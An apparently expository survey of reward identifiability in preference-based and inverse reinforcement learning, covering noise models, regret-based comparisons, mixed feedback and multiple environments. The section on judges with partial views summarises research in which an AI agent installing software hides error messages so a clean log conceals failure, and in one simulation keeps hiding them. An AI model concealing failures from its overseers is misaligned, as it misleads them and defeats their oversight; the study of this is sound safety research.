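Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that long courses can replace lotteries. A course that keeps returning to A on six days in ten and spends the other four in D has the same average daily reward as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of D. A choice between that course and one spent entirely in B therefore reveals almost the same thing as a choice between the gamble and B. The person only has to choose the better course more than half the time, but the argument also makes the fairly demanding assumption that they can take in a very long course and add up its rewards.

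### How much rests on the form of the noise

In the earlier example, the outcomes A, B, C and D are worth 1, x, y and 0. If the person chooses A over D 98.2 per cent of the time, B over D 95.3 per cent and A over B 73.1 per cent, the log odds under the Bradley–Terry model are 4, 3 and 1. Dividing 3 by 4 cancels the unknown λ and fixes x at 0.75.

But the exponential rule is an assumption. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, as in the probit model common in economics, the first two frequencies give x = 0.80. The third frequency would then differ slightly from the model's prediction, so a large enough sample could distinguish the two rules. Weaker assumptions allow a much wider range of values for x.

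| Assumption about the person's errors | What the answers imply about x |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | x = 0.75 |
| Larger differences always produce fewer errors | x is between 0.5 and 1 |
| The better outcome wins more than half the time | x is between 0 and 1 |

The interval from 0.5 to 1 arises because the person confuses A and B more often than B and D, so B must be closer in value to A than to D. If some pairs are harder to compare than others, this inference fails too and only the order remains. Skalse and colleagues likewise warn that their own method of recovering sizes depends very heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that it would not work with many other kinds of noise.

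Large differences in value make the problem worse. In the safe-or-risky example with λ = 1, a person would choose safety over the prize about once in 60,000 answers if w is 11, and about once in 8,000 if w is 9. Finding the best action therefore depends on measuring how often a very rare mistake occurs. If the person also presses the wrong button once in a thousand answers, a researcher using the Bradley–Terry formula will estimate w at about 6.9 in the first case and 6.8 in the second.

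Econometricians have worked out what can be inferred from choices without assuming any form of noise. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) allows any distribution of preferences across people, or across occasions for one person, as long as each choice is the best one under the preferences of the moment. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers choose the coast road over the motorway and 70 per cent choose the motorway over the hill road. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that 84 per cent will choose the coast road over the hill road. Without its assumption about noise, the sharp bounds on that share are 40 and 100 per cent. At least 40 per cent of drivers must have both of the observed preferences and therefore rank the coast road above the hill road, but everyone else could rank those two roads either way, so a majority could prefer the hill road. Kitamura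 and Stoye credit Manski (2007) with the result for finite sets of options.

### What people compare

The calculations so far assume that people judge a fragment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They imagine one fragment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car scrapes the wall but escapes a crash. The first has the higher partial return, because only the scrape is penalised, but most people would surely prefer the second.

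Their alternative is that people compare regret, here the value that the actions in a fragment lose relative to the best actions available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where V* and Q* are the values under an optimal policy and the sum runs over the steps of the fragment. This is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. The person then follows the Bradley–Terry rule, with lower regret in place of higher return. A losing lottery ticket and a winning one have the same regret, because buying either was the same decision.

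Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret always determine the optimal policies, even if the person makes no mistakes. A fragment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked fragments reveal all the optimal actions. In the safe-or-risky example, a person who compares regret ranks both results of the gamble, even the loss of 10, above safety if w is 11, and ranks both below safety if w is 9. Adding a constant to every reward also changes regret when it changes the best policy.

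To compare regret, people must already know which actions are best, and their answers reveal less about the reward itself. Shaping and successor-state redistribution leave every advantage, and therefore every regret, unchanged. Regret comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two gym rewards, and even unlimited answers leave the same ambiguity as the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person. Asking people reveals more than watching them only if they judge how good the events were rather than how wise the actions were.

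Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or partial return better predicts people's preferences. They taught subjects recruited online a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, in which reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The subjects then compared pairs of short fragments of play. After excluding inattentive subjects, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to prefer fragments that improved the vehicle's position.

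This is good evidence that people look beyond the fragment, though neither model predicted individual answers well. A loss of 0.57 means giving the subject's answer a probability of roughly 57 per cent on a typical question. With enough answers, both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model succeeded more often with small samples. Nothing in the game was random, so the experiment could not distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge their outcomes.

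Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret model requires people to have correct beliefs about the environment. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. They will favour moves to the left. A learner that knows the true layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that the left edge is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare

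r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

the reward so far plus their own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits r and V together, so a mistaken belief can go into V without distorting r. Two fragments that end in the same state have the same V, which cancels, and the comparison then concerns reward alone. In a simulation with 25 states, the method recovered the shared goal of two artificial judges with different beliefs, to within an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, after roughly 15,000 comparisons.

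The simulated judges followed the model exactly, so this is not evidence about people. The choice of fragments also matters, because if both fragments in every pair start in the same state, we can add Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to r and subtract Φ from V without changing any answer. The ambiguity from potential shaping then returns, and the data cannot separate what the person values from what they expect. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people compare advantages calculated from false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers what they want. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise between partial return and regret, in which the judge needs to understand only what follows from the policy being evaluated, not from the best policy.

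Which of these models fits people's choices may depend on what the researcher shows or teaches them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) displayed either the partial return or the regret of each fragment while subjects compared them. The subjects' answers shifted towards the displayed measure, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to use one of the two measures also worked within the same game. In a new game, only the training in partial return still had an effect, and the researchers suspect the regret training failed because the subjects were tired. A researcher who wants to learn the reward itself has reason to train people in partial return, since answers based on it can rule out shaping. In the original game, however, the rewards learned from such answers led to comparatively poor performance.

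Knox and colleagues discarded the response "can't tell", whereas Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as information about conflicting aims. In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, each course has several utilities, perhaps one for speed and one for safety. The odds of preferring one course to the other depend on the total difference in utility, and the chance of answering "incomparable" rises with how much the differences vary between aims. A route that is better by 3 on speed and worse by 1 on safety therefore produces the same answers as one that is worse by 1 on speed and better by 3 on safety. Drago and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied comparisons determine the total utility, but that with two aims the data cannot show which utility belongs to which aim. With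 three or more conflicting aims, infinitely many sets of separate utilities fit the data. The overall strength of the conflict is also unknown, because a sensitive judge of mild conflicts gives the same answers as an insensitive judge of severe ones. These ambiguities do not affect a machine that maximises total utility.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a person with a clear aim may not see everything relevant to it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software while a human judge sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so a clean log may conceal a failed installation. The judge forms beliefs B(s | o), the probability that the sequence of events s took place given the log o, and compares logs by their expected return under those beliefs.

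Suppose the researcher knows the judge's beliefs exactly and has unlimited answers following the Bradley–Terry rule. The answers then determine the expected return of every record, up to a constant. A change D(s) in the returns goes undetected if

Σ_s B(s | o) D(s) = 0 for every record o,

where the sum runs over all courses. The change must also be one that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity, and prove that it is exactly what remains unknown besides the constant. If the judge sees everything, the ambiguity is zero.

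In the installation example it is not zero. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge thinks the two cases equally likely after seeing that log, and that success is worth 6 with the messages on and 4 with them off. The judge's answers reveal only the average, 5. They would be the same if success were worth 0 with the messages on and 10 with them off, in which case the agent should turn the messages off.

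Successor-state redistribution also keeps an average reward fixed and lets the individual rewards vary, but in that case the environment determines which outcome occurs. Here the agent chooses the outcome, so the unknown difference between the rewards affects which policy is best.

A judge's limited view does not always leave the returns ambiguous. In a second example, the agent installs two packages, and by default the log shows nothing when the second installation succeeds, so the judge cannot tell whether the agent succeeded or skipped it. One change in the returns would average to zero under the judge's beliefs, but no reward function on the states can produce that change, so the judge's answers still determine the returns up to a constant. In cases like this, Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the researcher's model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in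 the inferred returns.

Lang and colleagues also tested four versions of the two examples with simulated judges. Learning as though the judge saw everything led to the wrong policy in all four. Using the judge's true beliefs led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the judge's answers left the reward for hiding them ambiguous. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

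## How much a second kind of data removes

If a judge sees only a log, the best action may stay unknown however many logs they compare. The researcher can then try another kind of data, perhaps by watching the judge install the software or letting them correct the agent's work. If the same reward function lies behind both kinds of data, it must be consistent with both, so the new identified set is the intersection of the two old ones. With f and g for the two kinds of data, it is

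{ R : f(R) = f(R*) and g(R) = g(R*) }.

An intersection is never larger than the sets that form it, so in principle more data cannot hurt. But if the intersection is the same as the set from the original data, the extra data have ruled nothing out.

### A second answer about the four outcomes

In the example with four outcomes, A is worth 1, D is worth 0, and B and C are worth x and y. The person preferred B to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A, so x ≥ 0.6. Suppose they now add that C is better than B, so y ≥ x.

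| What the person has stated | Area left | Bounds on x | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than the gamble | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| C is better than B | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

Together, the two answers give y ≥ x ≥ 0.6, so a machine can safely choose C over the gamble, although nobody asked the person about that choice. Neither answer alone bounds y. The choice between B and the gamble does not involve C, and the person could choose C over B even if C were worth almost nothing, as long as B were worth even less.

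If the person had said that B was better than C, the remaining area would have been 0.32 and y could still have been anything from 0 to 1. That answer would have removed only a fifth of the strip left before the question, while the opposite answer removes four-fifths, even though either answer halves the original square.

Area is a crude measure because it counts the remaining reward functions but ignores how bad a wrong choice among them could be. Learning that C is better than B shrinks the strip by four-fifths but does not change the bounds on x, so it does not help a machine choose between B and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of A.

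### When two kinds of data beat either one

Skalse and colleagues define an ordering on kinds of data. They call f no more ambiguous than g, written f ≤ g, if any two reward functions that produce the same f data also produce the same g data:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A researcher with unlimited f data could then work out the g data without collecting them. For example, the exact frequencies in the Bradley–Terry model determine which of two courses is better, and so determine the answers of a person who never errs, but those error-free answers do not reveal the frequencies. The ordering is partial because for some pairs of data sources, which Skalse and colleagues call incomparable, neither determines the other.

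Two incomparable data sources f and g, neither of which determines the other, are provably strictly less ambiguous together than either is alone. Any two reward functions that agree on the combined data also agree on the f data, so the combination is no more ambiguous than f. Because f does not determine g, some pair of reward functions produces the same f data but different g data, so the combination distinguishes them while f alone does not. The same argument works with f and g exchanged.

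Conversely, if one data source f already determines another source g, adding g to f rules out no further reward functions. Two sources together therefore rule out more than either does alone exactly when neither determines the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of Q-values and the returns of whole courses. Q-values leave only successor-state redistribution open. The returns of whole courses leave open some potential shaping, along with the rewards for transitions nobody can reach. We can work out what remains when a researcher knows both. Suppose two reward functions agree on all the returns and all the Q-values. Since the returns agree, the reward functions differ on every reachable step by γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for some potential Φ. Since the Q-values agree, this difference must average to zero for every action, so

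Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)].

In the state where Φ is furthest from zero, the size of Φ is then at most γ times itself, so Φ must be zero everywhere. Together, the two sources determine every reachable reward, although each alone leaves infinitely many possibilities.

Such good matches seem to be rare. Skalse and colleagues caution that, within one environment, most data sources appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity. For example, if we already know how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, comparisons by regret add no information about their reward. Comparisons of whole courses by return leave fewer rewards possible, but behaviour can't rule out any of those that remain. If everyone starts outside the gym, the two gym rewards from earlier fit both the comparisons and the record of joining and quitting. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in other environments instead.

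Their ordering also covers the uses of a reward function, such as finding an optimal policy. They find that most of the sources they study, with the notable exception of error-free comparisons, determine the optimal policies as long as the environment stays the same.

The theorem is about data sources, and it does not guarantee that adding a second one will reveal more about every person. Suppose a researcher asks someone to choose between B and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A, then between B and a gamble with a 0.8 chance. These questions are incomparable. If x is 0.7, the person chooses B the first time and the gamble the second, which puts x between 0.6 and 0.8. If x is 0.5, they choose the gamble both times, and the second answer adds nothing to the first.

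### Feedback as choice

To compare corrections and emergency stops with other feedback, it helps to write everything in one form. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed one in 2020, called reward-rational choice. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options to the person. A grounding function ψ translates each option c into a course of events with return G(ψ(c)), and the person chooses c with probability proportional to

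exp(G(ψ(c))/λ).

When the choice is between two courses of action, this is the Bradley–Terry model. As λ approaches zero, mistakes disappear and each choice becomes a set of inequalities on the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What an error-free person's choice implies |
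|---|---|
| Demonstration | The demonstrated course is at least as good as every other course from the same start |
| Comparison | The preferred course is at least as good as the other one |
| Correction | The corrected course is at least as good as the machine's own, from the same start |
| Emergency stop | Staying in the current state is at least as good as carrying on |

The form covers much more than this. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) lists a version for language, in which the options are sentences and each sentence stands for the courses of action that fit it. Even the state in which a machine finds the world can count as a choice, standing for the histories that could have led there. Brown and colleagues note that the options for a demonstration are all possible courses of action, which are usually too many to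 handle if the reward function is complicated. They also note that the form can't express rankings or examples of what not to do.

The same feedback can imply different things, because the choice of options and grounding function is part of the model of behaviour. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models an emergency stop as a reaction to mistakes the machine has already made, with recent mistakes counting more. Suppose a robot drives through a flower bed and returns to the path, and its owner then presses the stop button. Under Larian and colleagues' model, this means the owner thinks standing still is better than what the robot would do next, while under Baur and colleagues' model it means the owner objects to the robot having driven through the flower bed.

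### Few queries and many

Larian and colleagues measured how quickly each kind of feedback shrinks the identified set. They used a small grid of white and grey cells with one unknown weight for each colour, so a reward function is a point (w₁, w₂), which they restricted to a disc of radius 1. Each error-free choice removes everything on the wrong side of one or more lines through the centre. They sampled up to 20 random pieces of feedback of one kind, calculated the share of the disc that remained, and repeated this 100 times.

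With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

A demonstration can rule out more rankings than a comparison at first, but comparisons can rule out more as data accumulates. Suppose there are five routes from home to work, which a driver can rank in 120 ways. One demonstration reveals the best route and leaves 24 possible rankings, while one comparison of two routes leaves 60. Further demonstrations still leave 24, because the driver takes the same best route every day. Comparing all ten pairs of routes leaves one.

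On the grid, comparisons did not overtake demonstrations within 20 queries. One demonstration left only a thin wedge of the disc, and further demonstrations hardly narrowed it. Comparisons left a set almost as small after 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off with much larger sets remaining. Measuring by number of queries also favours demonstrations, because steering a machine through a whole task is usually more work than choosing between two recordings.

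The usefulness of each kind of feedback also depends on how the researcher selects the queries. In another test, on grids containing lava, Larian and colleagues drew feedback at random and checked how well the learned reward worked in new layouts. Emergency stops did better than comparisons. The stops mostly came just before the machine entered the lava, which had by far the largest weight in the true reward, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

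### Do comparisons contain everything else?

Larian and colleagues' Propositions 1 to 3 support the ranking for unlimited data. They state that when feedback is unlimited and error-free, the set of reward functions left by comparisons alone lies strictly inside each of the sets left by demonstrations alone, corrections alone and emergency stops alone, and has a smaller volume than each.

The main step of the proof is that every inequality in the table above compares two courses, so a person who compares all pairs of courses supplies every inequality that the other feedback could supply. Any further inequalities can only shrink the set.

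The set is strictly smaller only if some comparison has an answer that the other feedback does not imply. Larian and colleagues assume that such a comparison exists, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption is easy to accept for demonstrations, because they do not rank courses the person would never take. It fails for corrections if every course begins in the same state, because corrections can then also compare any two courses. For stops, the proof also assumes that staying put forever is a course the person could have compared, which is hardly true of an aircraft in flight.

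If the propositions hold, unlimited comparisons determine all the other feedback, so a researcher who has them gains nothing by adding demonstrations. The earlier counterexample appears to conflict with this. In it, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either −10 or a prize w with equal probability. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes show only that w is positive. But if an optimal person takes the risk, then (w − 10)/2 ≥ 0, so w is at least 10. This one demonstration rules out every positive w below 10, which no number of error-free comparisons of the outcomes could do.

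The results differ because Proposition 1 treats a demonstration as a single course that is at least as good as every alternative. Without chance, an optimal policy produces such a course. In the gamble, the right decision may lead to the loss of 10, which is worse than playing safe. A decision to gamble is evidence about an average over courses, and ranking the individual courses does not determine that average. Larian and colleagues tested their method in grids that involve no chance, so those results do not conflict with the counterexample. The proposition would also hold when chance is involved if people could compare gambles as well as single courses.

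When chance matters and people compare only single courses of events, demonstrations and comparisons can each rule out reward functions that the other allows, so it is worth having both. Suppose the value of losing the gamble, v, is also unknown. If the person takes the risk, then v + w ≥ 0. This allows v = 5 and w = −1, which would mean that the person prefers losing. Comparisons establish that v < 0 < w, but not which of the two is further from zero. Together, they show that losing is bad, that winning is good, and that winning is at least as good as losing is bad. If the person instead makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model with a known λ, the frequencies of their choices determine v and w exactly, and the demonstration is redundant again.

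### Experiments with mixed feedback

Researchers have also trained machines on several kinds of feedback at once. The three studies here used simulated people whose feedback came from a known reward function. They mainly measured how well a machine trained on the learned reward performed under the true one. None measured the size of the identified set, and good performance does not require a small set. They combined feedback in different ways, not all of which amount to taking an intersection.

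In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for ten control tasks, such as making a simulated body run or merging onto a motorway. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a type of situation is, and comparisons of such descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 items of each kind and averaged the six models. On one running task, HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. On another, Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single kind, even though it used six times as much feedback.

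Averaging can produce a reward function that fits none of the data. In the four-outcome example, x = 0.6 and y = 0 fits a preference for B over the gamble, and x = y = 0.2 fits C being at least as good as B. Their average, x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, contradicts both answers.

Metz and colleagues also found that an agent's performance was a poor indicator of how closely its learned reward matched the true one. In the Humanoid task, agents performed nearly as well as the expert after training on rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward.

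Brown and colleagues instead fitted one reward function to all the feedback together. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as preferable to anything the machine has done so far, and a bad one as worse. In four tasks, with 16 runs of each, it outperformed the common practice of fitting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Fitting in sequence risks losing information, because the later comparisons can move the reward function outside the set consistent with the demonstrations. However, LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use, so joint fitting may not explain the whole gain.

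To compare mixtures fairly, Brown and colleagues divided the feedback budget among the kinds in each mixture. A mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations, for instance, received half as many of each as a machine that learned from that kind alone. Good demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and Ant, comparisons with good demonstrations in Half Cheetah, and a mixture of all the kinds of feedback in Cliff Walking. Brown and colleagues describe these results as noisy, but note that comparisons with good demonstrations performed consistently well.

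The method of Baur and colleagues comes closest to an intersection. It multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability of each piece of feedback under that reward function, using an approximation to keep the calculation manageable. A reward function that fits any one kind of feedback badly therefore gets a low probability. They tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops in six tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one scores 100. The table gives average scores for the three grid tasks, first with a fixed amount of each kind of feedback, then with 64 items in total per combination.

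| Grid | Best single kind, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single kind, 64 in total | Best pair, 64 in total | All four, 64 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |

The fixed amounts were 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. All four together did best, but they also supplied more feedback than any single kind. When the total was limited to 64 items, demonstrations and ratings were the best pair in the cliff and sparse grids. In the trap grid, the best pair was ahead of comparisons alone by much less than the margin of error. Using all four kinds was no better than using the best single kind in the cliff grid, and worse in the other two. In a lunar-landing task, demonstrations alone beat every mixture under both budgets.

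Adding another kind of feedback cannot enlarge the set of reward functions that fit the data, so these lower scores do not show that extra kinds remove useful information. Spreading 64 items over four kinds leaves few of each. An automated search chose how to divide the items, and it could have given nearly all of them to the best pair. Its failure to match that pair's score probably reflects the difficulty of the search as much as the value of the feedback.

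Some of the gains from mixing may also come from reducing sampling error. The trap grid has 100 cells, so 64 comparisons cannot determine the reward of each one. Unlimited comparisons of sufficiently varied fragments could do so without any demonstrations, leaving at most a constant undetermined. A demonstration may therefore help here only because comparisons are scarce. That is a good practical reason to collect one, but it is not evidence that the demonstration resolves a failure of identification.

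Baur and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the grids, using a distance that is zero when the two differ only by shaping and scale. In the cliff grid with the fixed amounts, the distance was 0.59 for the best single kind of feedback and 0.48 for all four together. With all four, the machine scored 100 even though the reward it had learned was still some way from the true one. The distance describes only one estimate and doesn't measure how many other reward functions fit the feedback equally well.

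Mixing kinds of feedback can also compensate for a false assumption about one of them. When the simulated person was much slower to press the stop button than the method assumed, the score in the cliff grid fell from 84 to 29 with stops alone but stayed at 100 with all four kinds. But when the demonstrator was close to random and the method assumed near-perfect choices, the score with all four kinds fell from 100 to 38. An exact intersection lacks this protection, because one false inequality can exclude the true reward function and further data cannot restore it.

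## What more environments and more demonstrators add

Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. In the gym example, the person behaves the same way whether joining is the nuisance, as under the first reward function, or quitting is, as under the second.

Suppose the person moves to a town where the gym loses half of all cancellation requests, so a member who asks to quit has an even chance of still being a member next month. Asking is worth q whether or not it works, and everything else is as before. If we solve the maximum causal entropy model for the new gym with λ = 1, the two reward functions no longer predict the same behaviour.

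| | Old gym, either reward | New gym, first reward | New gym, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins when out | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| Asks to quit when a member | 27% | 34% | 21% |

Under the first reward function, asking carries no penalty and the person doesn't much mind if it fails. Under the second, each request carries a penalty of 2 and the person may have to repeat it, so they ask less often and are more reluctant to join.

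A researcher who knows the behaviour in both towns can work backwards. Let D be the amount by which V(member) exceeds V(out) in the old gym, and D′ the same difference in the new one. In the old gym, the log odds of choosing to be a member next month are −1 for someone who is out and 1 for a member. Call them u and w in the new gym. Then

j − o + 0.9D = −1 and m − q + 0.9D = 1,

j − o + 0.9D′ = u and m − q + 0.45D′ = w.

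Eliminating the rewards and D′ gives

D = (1.5 + u/2 − w)/0.45,

which is 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. Once D is known, the earlier formula for r(s, a) gives all four rewards up to an added constant.

The two environments have to differ by enough to measure. If the new gym lost only one request in a hundred, the divisor would be 0.009 instead of 0.45, and an error of 0.01 in w would move D by about 1.1, more than half the distance between the two reward functions.

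### When two environments are enough

Behaviour in one environment leaves potential shaping undetermined. For rewards on states and actions, a change in the reward therefore goes unnoticed in both environments only if it is a shaping change in each. Writing F¹_a and F²_a for the two transition matrices under action a, this requires potentials Φ¹ and Φ² with

(I − γF¹_a)Φ¹ = (I − γF²_a)Φ² for every action a.

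*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the condition in the same way, as two potentials that turn one reward into the same shaped reward. Constants always satisfy it, because Φ¹ = Φ² = c makes both sides equal to (1 − γ)c. In the gym example, staying out and remaining a member have the same consequences in both towns, which forces Φ¹ and Φ² to be equal. Quitting then requires

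Φ(member) − 0.9Φ(out) = Φ(member) − 0.45Φ(out) − 0.45Φ(member),

so Φ(member) = Φ(out), and only constants survive.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* calls a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the condition has no other solutions, and proves that behaviour in such a pair determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test a computer can run. They place the matrices I − γ₁F¹_a and I − γ₂F²_a side by side for each action, then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value of the two potentials. The behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, so that its equations leave only one direction free. In 100 randomly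 generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The matrix also had the required rank for a grid of 100 cells in which moves went astray more often in one environment than in the other.

The environments can be identical if the discount factors differ. In that case, the test is whether the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank n − 1. The gym passes this test, so a patient person and an impatient person with the same reward function would together reveal it up to a constant. However, the researcher must know both discount factors, which cannot be inferred from choices alone, and must have reason to believe the two people want the same things. Rolland and colleagues point out that observing one person whose environment changes over time would also work.

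A known deadline can make even a second environment unnecessary. Suppose the person will leave town after two more decisions, and being a member at that point is worth nothing. The last decision has no future consequences to weigh, so its log odds reveal j − o and m − q directly. The decision before that reveals how much better it is to start the last month as a member, which determines the remaining difference between q and o. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves a general version of this result for tasks of fixed length, provided that the reward does not change over time, the researcher knows the value of each final state, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied futures.

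These results hold only if the person errs in a known way. Amin and Singh had already shown in 2016 that if the person never errs, a suitably chosen series of environments determines a reward attached to states up to a positive multiple and a constant. The exception is the zero reward, which no experiment can rule out. Each gamble in the four-outcome example is a small environment of this kind. If the researcher always sets the chance of A at the midpoint of the current bounds on x, each choice halves the interval, and ten choices narrow it to less than 0.001.

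### What no number of environments reveals

Some ambiguities remain however many environments the researcher observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose future depends only on its own past, such as the weather. If every reward were 5 higher on sunny days, the person would make the same decisions, even in a town with a different climate, because nobody can make the sun shine. The bonus would matter only if a machine could affect how much sunshine the person gets, perhaps by choosing where they live.

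A machine often doesn't need to know the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits a person's behaviour in two environments also produces the right behaviour in a third. This holds exactly when watching the person in the third environment would rule out no further rewards. In the rank test, this means that adding the third environment's equations and its n unknown values must raise the rank by exactly n.

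One experiment used a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent around. With demonstrators in four different wind conditions, the reward was still ambiguous, but further demonstrators added nothing. A reward learned from the four gave the best policy under a wind distribution none of them had faced.

They also tested a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity is exogenous. Two environments gave a rank of 552, well short of the 799 needed. When they added only the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, the capital left after depreciation, and new investment), the behaviour determined the reward exactly, with no free constant.

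### Rewards that depend on what happens next

So far, each action has had the same reward in both environments. That may be false if the reward depends on the next state. A driver who dislikes traffic jams gets a lower average reward from taking the same road in an environment where jams are more common, even though their tastes have not changed.

Skalse and colleagues prove a negative result for such rewards (Theorem 4.2). It concerns a training environment and a second environment where the machine will act. For any true reward function, and any numbers assigned to the actions in each state, some reward function has the same expected rewards as the true one throughout the training environment. In the second environment, that function's expected rewards equal the assigned numbers wherever the transition probabilities differ from those in training.

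A road that is equally likely to be clear or jammed shows how this works. Suppose its true reward is 1 either way, and in another city the same kind of road is clear nine times in ten. Let x be the learned reward for a clear road and y for a jammed one. To fit the training data and give the road an expected reward of −100 in the new city, they must satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = −100.

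The solution is x = −125.25 and y = 127.25. We could replace −100 with any other number and still find a solution, because two different sets of odds always give two independent equations. The learned reward fits the first city perfectly, but in the second city a machine using it would accept almost any alternative to avoid the road.

The theorem applies to all data that a researcher could calculate from Q-values, including the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person and comparisons by regret. It does not apply to comparisons of fragments by return, because they rule out successor-state redistribution.

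The result also depends on allowing rewards of any size. If their size is limited, a small change in the odds creates only a little uncertainty about the expected reward. For example, if we know that x and y are between −10 and 10, the expected reward in the new city must be between −6.2 and 8.2 when the road there is clear 90 per cent of the time, but between 0.82 and 1.18 when it is clear 51 per cent of the time.

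If rewards depend only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute and the theorem no longer applies. The gym example also relied on that assumption. We got the second reward function by shaping the first, with a potential of 2 for members. If we apply the same shaping to each possible next state, it lowers the reward by 2 for a successful cancellation but by only 0.2 for a lost request. A person with these rewards behaves exactly like someone with the first reward function in both towns, because shaping with a fixed discount factor preserves behaviour in every environment. The second town distinguishes the two reward functions only if a cancellation request is equally unpleasant whether or not it works.

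This remaining ambiguity is harmless if the machine has the same discount factor and only has to choose good policies, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the person enjoys the gym.

### Choosing the environments

What can happen in the environment also limits what comparisons and corrections can reveal. Larian and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of lava cells a robot crosses. The answer to a comparison depends on how the features differ between two courses of action. In a building without lava, no two courses of action differ in the number of lava cells crossed, so even unlimited feedback leaves the weight on lava unknown.

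Their Theorem 1 generalises this. Suppose the second environment offers a feature difference that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Then some reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts feedback from the second. The proof changes the true weights in a way that affects no comparison in the first environment but affects at least one in the second. If the change is large enough, it reverses at least one preference in the second environment.

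This condition is sufficient for ambiguity but not necessary. Error-free feedback gives inequalities, which usually leave a range of possible weights even when the environment has feature differences in every direction. Larian and colleagues drew 200 small layouts, each with two colours of cell, and calculated which weights were consistent with the optimal behaviour. The possible weights formed a thin wedge in some layouts and a much larger region in others.

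Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, a method for choosing environments, starts from a list of every distinct inequality that feedback in any training environment could supply. It picks the environment that supplies the most inequalities, then keeps adding the environment that supplies the most new inequalities until the chosen environments supply every inequality on the list. It then chooses individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

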